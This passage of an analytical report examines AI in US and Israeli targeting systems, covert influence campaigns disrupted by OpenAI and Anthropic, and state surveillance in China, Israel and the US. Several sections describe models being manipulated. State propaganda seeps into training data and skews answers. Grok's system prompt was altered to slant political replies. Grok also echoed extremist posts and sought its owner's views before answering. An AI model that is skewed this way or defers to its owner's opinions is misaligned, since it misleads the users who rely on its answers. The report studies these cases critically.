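| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Most of the increase therefore came from the larger number of strikes, and the rest came from more deaths per strike.

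Other policies changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let more junior commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without Maven. The two years before Maven include some months under the looser rules, so the comparison does not separate Maven's effect from theirs.

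There is no natural experiment for Somalia like those on radio. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven may have caused part of the rise in deaths by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, or deaths might have risen further without it.

Shabibi draws a more defensible conclusion in the version for the Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), where he writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Placing the burden of proof on those advocates is reasonable, since the Pentagon holds the records that could settle the matter.

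The counts are also uncertain. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) gave Airwars' estimate as 71 to 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military admitted two. Airwars' new minimum for only four of those years is 104, so it has apparently learned of more deaths or changed how it counts them.

A correct detection by AI can still lead to a strike on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed. People had to decide who was in it, and the ground commander ordered an attack. Two of the men inside died and another lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

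In February 2024, strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that the US military acknowledged were AI-assisted. The military's acknowledgement of AI use covers the series as a whole and does not show that an algorithm picked the place where he died. Airwars notes that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

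### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system is used to find people, whereas Maven is mostly used to find objects and places. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said a sample check had found Lavender wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure repeated in Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

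The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Georgia Tech also classes Lavender as decision support. The officers and the army disagree mainly about how carefully people checked its output, and no outsider has been able to inspect the records.

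Lavender is a narrow system, which affects how much can be blamed on general-purpose AI. A state with enough data on a population could already rank the people in it before language models existed.

### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

Ukrainian and Russian pilots steer small attack drones by live video, and each side jams the other's radio links. Georgia Tech reports that some drones therefore use AI to acquire targets without a human operator. The model has to run on the drone itself, so it is a small image model rather than a chatbot.

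A drone's autonomy depends on whether a person or its software chooses the target. If a pilot picks out a truck and the software only follows it for the last few hundred metres, a person has made the decision. If the drone searches an area and attacks whatever it has been trained to recognise as a target, it is a fully autonomous weapon. Both types can carry much the same hardware, so someone who saw the strike could not easily tell which type had been used.

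Governments meeting at the UN in November 2026 were considering whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition before them covered only single systems that both select a target and strike it. Bot Mutiny points out that this would exclude Maven, even though Maven's recommendations may affect far more strikes than a drone that flies itself for only the last few seconds.

Drone autonomy also spreads power more readily than Maven does. It works on cheap aircraft, and it has helped a country with a smaller army hold off a larger one.

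### What speed has achieved

The military argues for AI on the grounds of speed, smaller staffs and better information. Cooper has said that AI turns processes that took hours or days into seconds. Some of the benefit is defensive. The Washington Institute's article, by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who credits AI with cutting the time to warn aircrew of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If that is accurate, the faster warnings have probably saved lives without adding strikes. Palantir argues that its technology also helps protect civilians. Nearly all the supporting figures come from people who command or sell the systems, and more of the figures measure time saved than mistakes avoided.

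More strikes did not bring victory over Iran. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting systems help an army generate as many strikes as possible but do not address whether those strikes serve a larger purpose. Nine months after the first attack, Iran was still hitting US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz.

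Cooper used a different measure, saying the campaign had met its military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to project power. Both men could be right, since an air force can destroy its targets and still fail to change an enemy's policy, as happened in Germany, Korea and Vietnam long before AI. AI changed where the bottleneck was. By July, according to Güngör, the Americans were short of missiles to defend their own bases, a shortage that targeting software could not fix.

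### Fewer staff and more powerful suppliers

Maven only partly fits the theory of human refusal. A war still takes many thousands of people to fly aircraft, load missiles and guard bases. Maven reduces the number of analysts and planners needed, who are few but are the people best placed to notice that a target is a school. A crew that launches a cruise missile from far away has little chance to see what is at the coordinates.

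Refusal by workers has already failed once to stop the Pentagon's Maven programme. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees of Google, Maven's first AI contractor, signed a letter against the work. Google then let the contract expire, and Palantir took over. Google has since dropped its restrictions on military work, and in April 2026 the Pentagon named it, with OpenAI and xAI, as a possible replacement for Anthropic.

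A supplier can have more influence than its employees, but the Iran war suggests that this influence is limited too. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products hours before the bombing began, after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. The military kept using Claude because it had no replacement ready. One person told the Washington Post that if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the government could use its legal powers to keep the technology. Anthropic may therefore not have been able to use the Pentagon's dependence as leverage.

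Palantir would probably be harder to replace than any language model. Three other companies can supply a model, but Palantir's software contains the map and the data connections, and its users, who numbered more than 20,000 in mid-2025 according to Republic World, are accustomed to it. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that every US combatant command uses the software. The deputy defense secretary has decided to make it a permanent budget programme, and several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

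*Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI* records that Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in Britain and Europe, said that a human always makes the final decision and that the customer is responsible for what the system produces. At Minab, some of the customer's staff had assumed that the system was checking the data.

States that can afford the necessary infrastructure and skilled people have the advantage. According to Georgia Tech, the United States can use AI in war only because it has invested in both for decades. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called this "a have, have-not world". Some allies gain access through the United States. Central Command reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen, and it has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. Such partners can strike more effectively than before, but only as long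 as the United States allows it.

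## Records of AI in influence campaigns

Producing propaganda takes far fewer resources than building a system like Maven, which few states could do. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program to write at least 300 false news stories supporting the Awami League, a party out of power. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this and eight other influence campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed the work or that the resulting videos spread beyond the channels that posted them.

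### The parts of a campaign

A covert campaign needs accounts that hide who is speaking, content to post, a way to get it in front of people, and a way to measure the results. Of these, AI has most reduced the cost of producing content.

Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran a campaign around the 2016 US election, had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. By contrast, Anthropic traced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites, to a single Claude account at LKM Company, a French advertising agency. But the Russian agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, while most of LKM's articles drew little visible response. Researchers still disagree about whether even the Russian campaign had much effect.

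OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views for its tweet, while one with 827 followers got 57. The size of the audience probably explains most of that gap, though six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed.

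AI can give a fake account a profile picture and a backstory, but platforms can still delete the account. A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by its operators' count. AI can also build the dashboards that show clients their results, though the results may mean little. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to a Turkish technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. The platform's users could choose how many artificial views each target received, and one requested a million views in support of Malaysia's prime minister.

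Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) get more attention than these savings in labour. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who make or counter political content in Taiwan and India, and concluded that efficiency mattered more than deceptive deepfakes.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence campaign. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American partisan site. It then began using AI to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The published text sometimes included notes generated by the model, such as a statement that the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump, in line with the context the model had received. Other notes included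 scores for the articles' importance, which suggests that AI also helped to choose them.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used this switch to study what AI changed. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI. They used the site's busier months as the baseline because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their staff, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

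Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main evidence is a diversity score that rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but the score measures how many topics each article mixes. A site that covered every subject, with each article about only one, would score zero. They have better evidence that the site's subjects changed. Articles after the switch were more likely to mention guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

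In a survey experiment, the site's AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as its older ones, which it had stolen from established outlets, and readers found the site no less credible. Newer models have been more persuasive in experiments.

The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a working newsroom. Its most successful stories were carefully crafted fictions, such as the claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, similar sites soon appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.

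### Campaigns that developers caught in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform, a Category 3 campaign reaches several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 campaign gets into mainstream media.

Two of OpenAI's later reports describe campaigns with small audiences. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a supposed research institute whose "sovereignty" index rated Russia favourably. The institute needed little AI to fill its website, because 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

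| Campaign | Who ran it, according to the developer | Audience | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | An operator linked to the Wagner Group's influence branch | Daily FM broadcasts; local news outlets | 4 | Anthropic |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Russian speakers and a hired operator in Pakistan | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some regional news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |
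| Articles on African politics by an invented academic | An operator probably in Russia | A page with 3,000 followers; African news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Posts for Rybar and other accounts | Users linked to Rybar | Accounts with tens of thousands of followers | High 3 | OpenAI |
| Fake research institute | Operators in Russia | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 | OpenAI |
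| Attacks on the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts; real audience unconfirmed | 3 | Anthropic |
| Iranian "soft war" | People working for three state propaganda bodies | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guard | 3 | Anthropic |
| 70 fake news sites | LKM Company | Little visible response | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | About 1,000 fake accounts; no sign of real followers | 2 | Anthropic |
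| Posts about US data centres and tariffs | Operators probably in China, some at a firm working for provincial governments | Little or no response | 1 | OpenAI |

The scale records where content appears, not how many people believe it. The Argentine campaign reached Category 4 because a few regional news sites published its articles, although hardly anyone reacted to its posts.

Anthropic found the largest real audiences where state media distributed the content. In the Central African Republic, the operators used Claude to write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group had founded. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for judging employees' articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. In other cases, people working for the Russian state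 outlets Sputnik and RT used Claude as a sub-editor. AI increased output per person in these newsrooms, which already had transmitters and an audience.

The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan the campaign against Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

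Refusal did not stop either operation. But OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi from the Chinese user's requests, and after the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic, the company could examine the other operator's requests. The developer of a closed model can therefore partly replace the people who might once have leaked a plot, because it can read what its customers ask and publish what it learns. It can't see those requests when the operators run an open-weight model on their own computers.

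OpenAI has an interest in its findings about data centres because it needs more data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. But the company acknowledges in its report that the campaign exploited existing public concerns, and says it found no meaningful spread.

### Why successful campaigns might go unseen

Covert campaigns may rarely work, or developers may mostly catch the ones that fail. Suppose that 10 of 100 campaigns win a large audience, and that developers catch one of those 10 and 30 of the 90 that fail. Successful campaigns would then make up about 3% of those caught, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

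A developer can see only its own customers' activity. The operator behind the invented academic also used Google's Gemini for images, so OpenAI could see only part of the work. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. The Chinese user's reports described hundreds of staff and open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local computers.

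Early detection also lowers the measured audience. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still writing the material, and it may close their accounts before they find any readers. Once the material leaves Claude, the company has to rely on public posts and other people's research. Its published cases are also not a random sample, since it chose the most notable ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of over 40 networks by October 2025, but this includes scams and hacking, so it is not a count of influence campaigns.

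Large successes would also probably be noticed, because a story that reaches millions attracts journalists and rival politicians. Outsiders exposed DC Weekly, for example, without a tip from an AI company. The Chinese user's reports offer another check, because they cover posts made without ChatGPT. One unit claimed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but reported that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments, even though it had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

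Some campaigns can succeed without a large audience, by silencing one critic or deceiving thirty people, and a count of views would miss that success. The same Chinese user described filing thousands of false complaints against a dissident, Hui Bo. When OpenAI checked, Hui Bo's X account was under restrictions, but OpenAI could not confirm the cause. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's posts and then imitate him in private conversations with his contacts.

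Officials are another small audience. The operator working for the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council under the name of a real Sudanese organisation. Anthropic says in its summary that testimony was delivered in a live session, but says in its case study that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

There is therefore strong evidence that mass posting from new accounts rarely reaches many people, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of campaigns that use a trusted outlet, a popular account or a friend's name.

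Fewer people in the US government are now looking for such campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence. The 2026 reports by OpenAI and Anthropic all preceded the US midterm elections of 3 November, so they cannot show whether covert AI campaigns affected the vote. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that no such campaigns took place.

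### What GoLaxy claimed

Leaked company files can reveal campaigns that AI developers never see. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of 399 leaked pages from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

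GoLaxy publicly offers to analyse opinion for companies and the government, but it was also privately selling a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. According to the researchers' account, as summarised by Lawfare, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. In The Register, Thomson quotes the company's claims that it could target people in real time and had "already produced certain political effects".

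Many of the files are sales material. NewsDay's *Inside China's surveillance and propaganda industries* lists pitch decks, brochures, sales targets and complaints from unhappy employees. The files are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell and thought its customers wanted, but not that the product worked, because a company looking for contracts has reason to boast. Information about its past customers also comes partly from GoLaxy itself. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, write that the company "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military.

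Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) makes a stronger claim about Hong Kong and Taiwan, where it says GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns. The Hong Kong work dates from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so it is little evidence of what current language models add. The evidence for the United States is even weaker. The Record reports that the files included photographs of Americans and that the company was "possibly" at work there. The photographs suggest that GoLaxy had collected information on those people, but they don't show that it had tried to influence anyone.

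Other evidence makes it plausible that GoLaxy had willing buyers. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) used procurement records and company websites, as well as the leaked files, to describe a large Chinese industry that monitors and manages public opinion. OpenAI's data-centre case also appeared to involve a private company serving provincial governments. AI may matter to the Chinese state less for new abilities than for letting it buy more of a service it already used.

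### State media in the answers of AI models

A government can also try to influence the answers other people's chatbots give. Its articles can enter a model's training data and affect its weights, or a chatbot can find them when it searches the web.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a test of ten leading AI tools on false claims from the network. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time.

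The test concentrated on claims the network was spreading, so that figure does not mean that a third of all answers about Russia are propaganda. If nobody else has written about an invented scandal, a search may return only the sites that invented it. The test also does not separate the effect of training from the effect of searching. The difference matters because a developer can block a website from searches in a day, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

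Hannah Waight and colleagues found large amounts of text coordinated by Chinese state media in an open collection of Chinese training data, and showed that commercial models had memorised phrases typical of it. When they trained an open-weight model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. The further training is the strongest evidence because it shows that propaganda can make a model's answers more favourable, but it does not show how much of the slant in any commercial model comes from propaganda.

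A state that dominates what people publish in a language can affect foreign models trained on that text without paying for chips or fake accounts. The effect should be largest in languages where independent writing is scarce, and the company that owns the model may not notice it.

### When the owner changes the instructions

A chatbot's owner can act more directly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every user's question. This takes minutes and requires no new training. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how quickly such a change can affect a chatbot with a large audience.

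In February, users discovered that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May, when asked unrelated questions, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often raised. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, review changes before they took effect and monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

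In July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, days after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. xAI said an update to the code around the model, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The version of Grok released that month also sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when users asked the model what it thought, it had looked for the views of the company or its owner. The company changed the instructions again.

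Outsiders cannot verify these explanations. If xAI's account of the February and May changes is right, one employee could alter the political answers of a chatbot built into a major social network. The July failures look more like poor control over the product than a plan to persuade anyone. No published experiment has tested whether any of the changes affected users' opinions.

Even so, Grok already had an audience asking it questions, which most of the covert campaigns lacked. Slanting its answers required no fake accounts, and people could not avoid the slant by learning to spot suspicious strangers. Users caught these changes because the answers were so strange. Publishing the instructions makes similar changes easier to catch, but xAI could also slant Grok through training, which would not appear in the instructions.

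## Records of AI in surveillance

Surveillance agencies don't have to win people's attention as propagandists do, because people supply the material by talking, travelling and walking past cameras. For decades, agencies collected far more than their staff could examine, so they stored video and phone calls that nobody reviewed.

Narrow AI eased part of this shortage in the 2010s. Face recognition could find one person in thousands of hours of video, and keyword searches could find every message containing a chosen word. But a search for "bomb" returns jokes and film reviews, and misses plotters who call the bomb a cake. A language model can sometimes use the rest of the conversation to tell which messages are about a real bomb. It can also translate, match names and write summaries, as in the example of the 20,000 intercepted messages. Old archives become more useful too, because an officer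 can ask about things nobody was looking for when the agency recorded the calls.

### The price of reading everything

Suppose a government records an hour of speech a day from each of a million people. At 150 words a minute, each person produces 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens, the pieces of words AI companies use to price text. Together they produce 12 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a typical price for small models, processing all of it would cost $1,200 a day. A stronger model at $2 per million tokens would cost $24,000 a day, or less than $9 per person per year.

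The same job would take 125,000 people working eight-hour days, which is more than the Stasi's full-time staff, and they would hear each conversation once.

The calculation leaves out transcription and storage. At an invented price of 10 cents an hour, transcription would add $100,000 a day, several times the cost of the reading. Text messages are much cheaper to monitor than calls because they need no transcription. The government would also need access to the speech, through telephone companies or microphones. Money would no longer be much of an obstacle for a state that already has this access.

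### Who gets flagged

Reading everything is useful only if the system can identify the real targets. In a second illustration, a system screens 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real targets. It catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 targets and 99,990 other people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are targets. The other rows of the table show how much this result depends on the false alarm rate.

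| False alarm rate | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |

A police force that had to justify each arrest to a court could do little with the first list, but a repressive state might still want it. The state can refuse passports to people on the list, question them or watch them more closely, without having to arrest them all. People flagged by mistake cannot sue or complain to a free press. The state's rulers may also think that missing one protest organiser is worse than harassing a hundred people who had no plans to protest.

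The list could also frighten people into obedience. Most of the people flagged are innocent, but a target has a 90% chance of being flagged and anyone else has only a 1% chance, so staying out of politics cuts a person's risk by a factor of 90. The effect weakens if the authorities keep widening the definition of a target, because obedience then offers less safety.

In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a large scale, police used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help decide whom to investigate and arrest. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) write in *The party's AI* that early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow the system without question.

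### Face recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether automated surveillance suppresses protest comes from research on face recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 news reports of protests, political demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with local governments' purchases of the technology. In one of these purchases, in 2018, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

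Police bought more face recognition technology in the three months after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so police do not seem to have been buying mainly in anticipation of it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

It is harder to show that the purchases reduced protest, because police bought the most AI where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using local weather, as the radio studies used hills. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, the weather in a given place affected whether people there protested too. They tested whether weather that favoured protest had less effect in places where the police had already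 bought more AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's accumulated AI purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the same increase in the combined measure cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

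However, the estimate is imprecise, and two of the four versions of the main result miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The weather was outside anyone's control, but the police chose where to buy AI and may have adopted other methods of repression at the same time. The measure of unrest also depends on news reports. If the police with the best technology are also the best at keeping protests out of the news, face recognition would look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues found similar effects for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

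Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and assigned a larger share of new recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is rare statistical support for the theory that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. The forces still needed officers, though, and were far from automated.

Repression also helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. Companies whose first police contract followed unrest produced about 49% more software within two years than they otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The Chinese government's fear of protest may therefore have improved surveillance technology and made it easier for other governments to buy. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end before police could use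 modern language models.

### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

Ryan and his co-authors at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, looked for those newer uses in procurement notices, company documents and official announcements. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the research.

Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had connected DeepSeek's R1 model to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city and includes a police system. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan County said their new platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. These announcements are good evidence that police forces want to be seen using language models, but weaker evidence that the models have improved their work. Ryan and colleagues describe these uses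 as still at a fairly early stage.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in 2025. Their system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send a form to a senior official for approval. The same applies if the system recommends prosecution and the prosecutor decides against it.

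Humans are supposed to check the output of the American and Israeli targeting systems, but the Shanghai system also checks the prosecutors who use it. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so the state hardly needed AI to win more convictions. The system gives the state closer control over its prosecutors, who can no longer show mercy without leaving a record. This would make it harder for an official to resist an unjust order quietly by dropping a case or recommending a light sentence. Two academics who studied an earlier version found that prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendations but not its data, methods or accuracy.

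AI also does much of the work of online censorship, but it has not replaced human censors. Ryan and colleagues reviewed about 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies still wanted people with political judgement who could recognise satire and coded references that software misses. The most common salary range was about $420 to $840 a month. New employees would also report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it, which may eventually reduce the need for human censors.

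Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post, so smaller firms buy censorship software from Tencent and Baidu. Tencent's software covers workplace chats and gives users risk scores. Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools for these cases focus on fraud and cybercrime, but it could work with the police on political cases in the same way.

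Minority languages have offered some protection from automated monitoring. Commercial Chinese models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because these languages have too few speakers for good models to be profitable, so the government is paying for the work. A state laboratory founded in Beijing in 2023 is developing models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its stated purposes is to monitor public opinion and give early warning of trouble. The laboratory also collects material from countries along the Belt and Road, China's network of foreign infrastructure projects. If the models work, people who speak these languages will lose some privacy both in China and abroad.

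### Customers who asked for monitoring tools

AI companies sometimes see plans that governments keep out of official announcements, because the planners ask the companies' chatbots for help. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. The tool was supposed to search social media for calls to join human rights demonstrations abroad. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these claims.

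One user asked ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, but the tool did not run on ChatGPT. It relied mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, the same small open-weight model that researchers had trained to be more persuasive. OpenAI could close the accounts, but neither OpenAI nor Meta, which had released Llama, could switch off the tool's copy of the model.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by Uyghurs. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records to find "high-risk" people, a category the proposal did not define. Other users asked ChatGPT who funded a critic's X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model gave them only public information, which answered neither question.

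In June 2026, OpenAI reported that accounts using the vocabulary of the Chinese police had asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" online. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but offered no ideas for collecting it. A security agency may not need advice on collection, so this partial refusal probably hindered the users little.

OpenAI said in its 2025 findings that the activity looked like the work of individuals, not of whole institutions adopting ChatGPT. The requests are evidence of what some officials and contractors wanted to build, but they do not show that anyone built the Uyghur warning system or that the protest monitor worked.

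### Israel's model of Palestinian speech

In March 2025, +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was building its own language model, trained on millions of Arabic conversations intercepted from Palestinians. The article, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, was part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

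The Jerusalem Post reported that the unit wanted the model to understand spoken Palestinian and Lebanese dialects and to answer questions about the people it was monitoring. As with Uyghur in China, a state was paying for a better model because existing ones were weak in a language it wanted to monitor. An intelligence agency can build such models unusually well because it has recordings of private speech that no AI company could lawfully collect, and here the training data came from Palestinians, whom the system was meant to watch.

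The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reports that a former intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the project revealed part of it in a public talk. The model's existence is therefore more certain than that of many reported secret systems. Its accuracy is unknown, and experts warned that such models make mistakes and can worsen existing biases. Few Palestinians arrested because of such a mistake would be able to find out why.

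From 2022, Unit 8200 stored recordings of a huge number of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. The article reproduces reporting based on leaked documents and 11 sources. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

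In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to the unit, after an internal review found evidence supporting parts of this reporting. Few large technology companies have withdrawn services from an allied country's intelligence agency. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the arrangement, and it said it had not looked at the customer's data during its review. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its archive elsewhere soon after the first articles appeared. An agency can continue its surveillance after a cloud company withdraws, as long as it keeps a copy of the data and another company will store it.

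### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Governments can also assemble files on people from records they already hold or can buy. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people from the United States, awarded Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. The system was meant to help ICE choose whom to deport and track each case through to removal. ICE also uses a language model to summarise and translate tips from the public. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was starting to use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas.

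Neither agency has published figures showing how often these systems pick the wrong person. Such mistakes are more likely to do harm because the government needs much less proof to cancel a visa than to convict someone of a crime, and people facing deportation have no right to a lawyer at public expense. A democracy may therefore tolerate many false alarms when they affect people with fewer rights.

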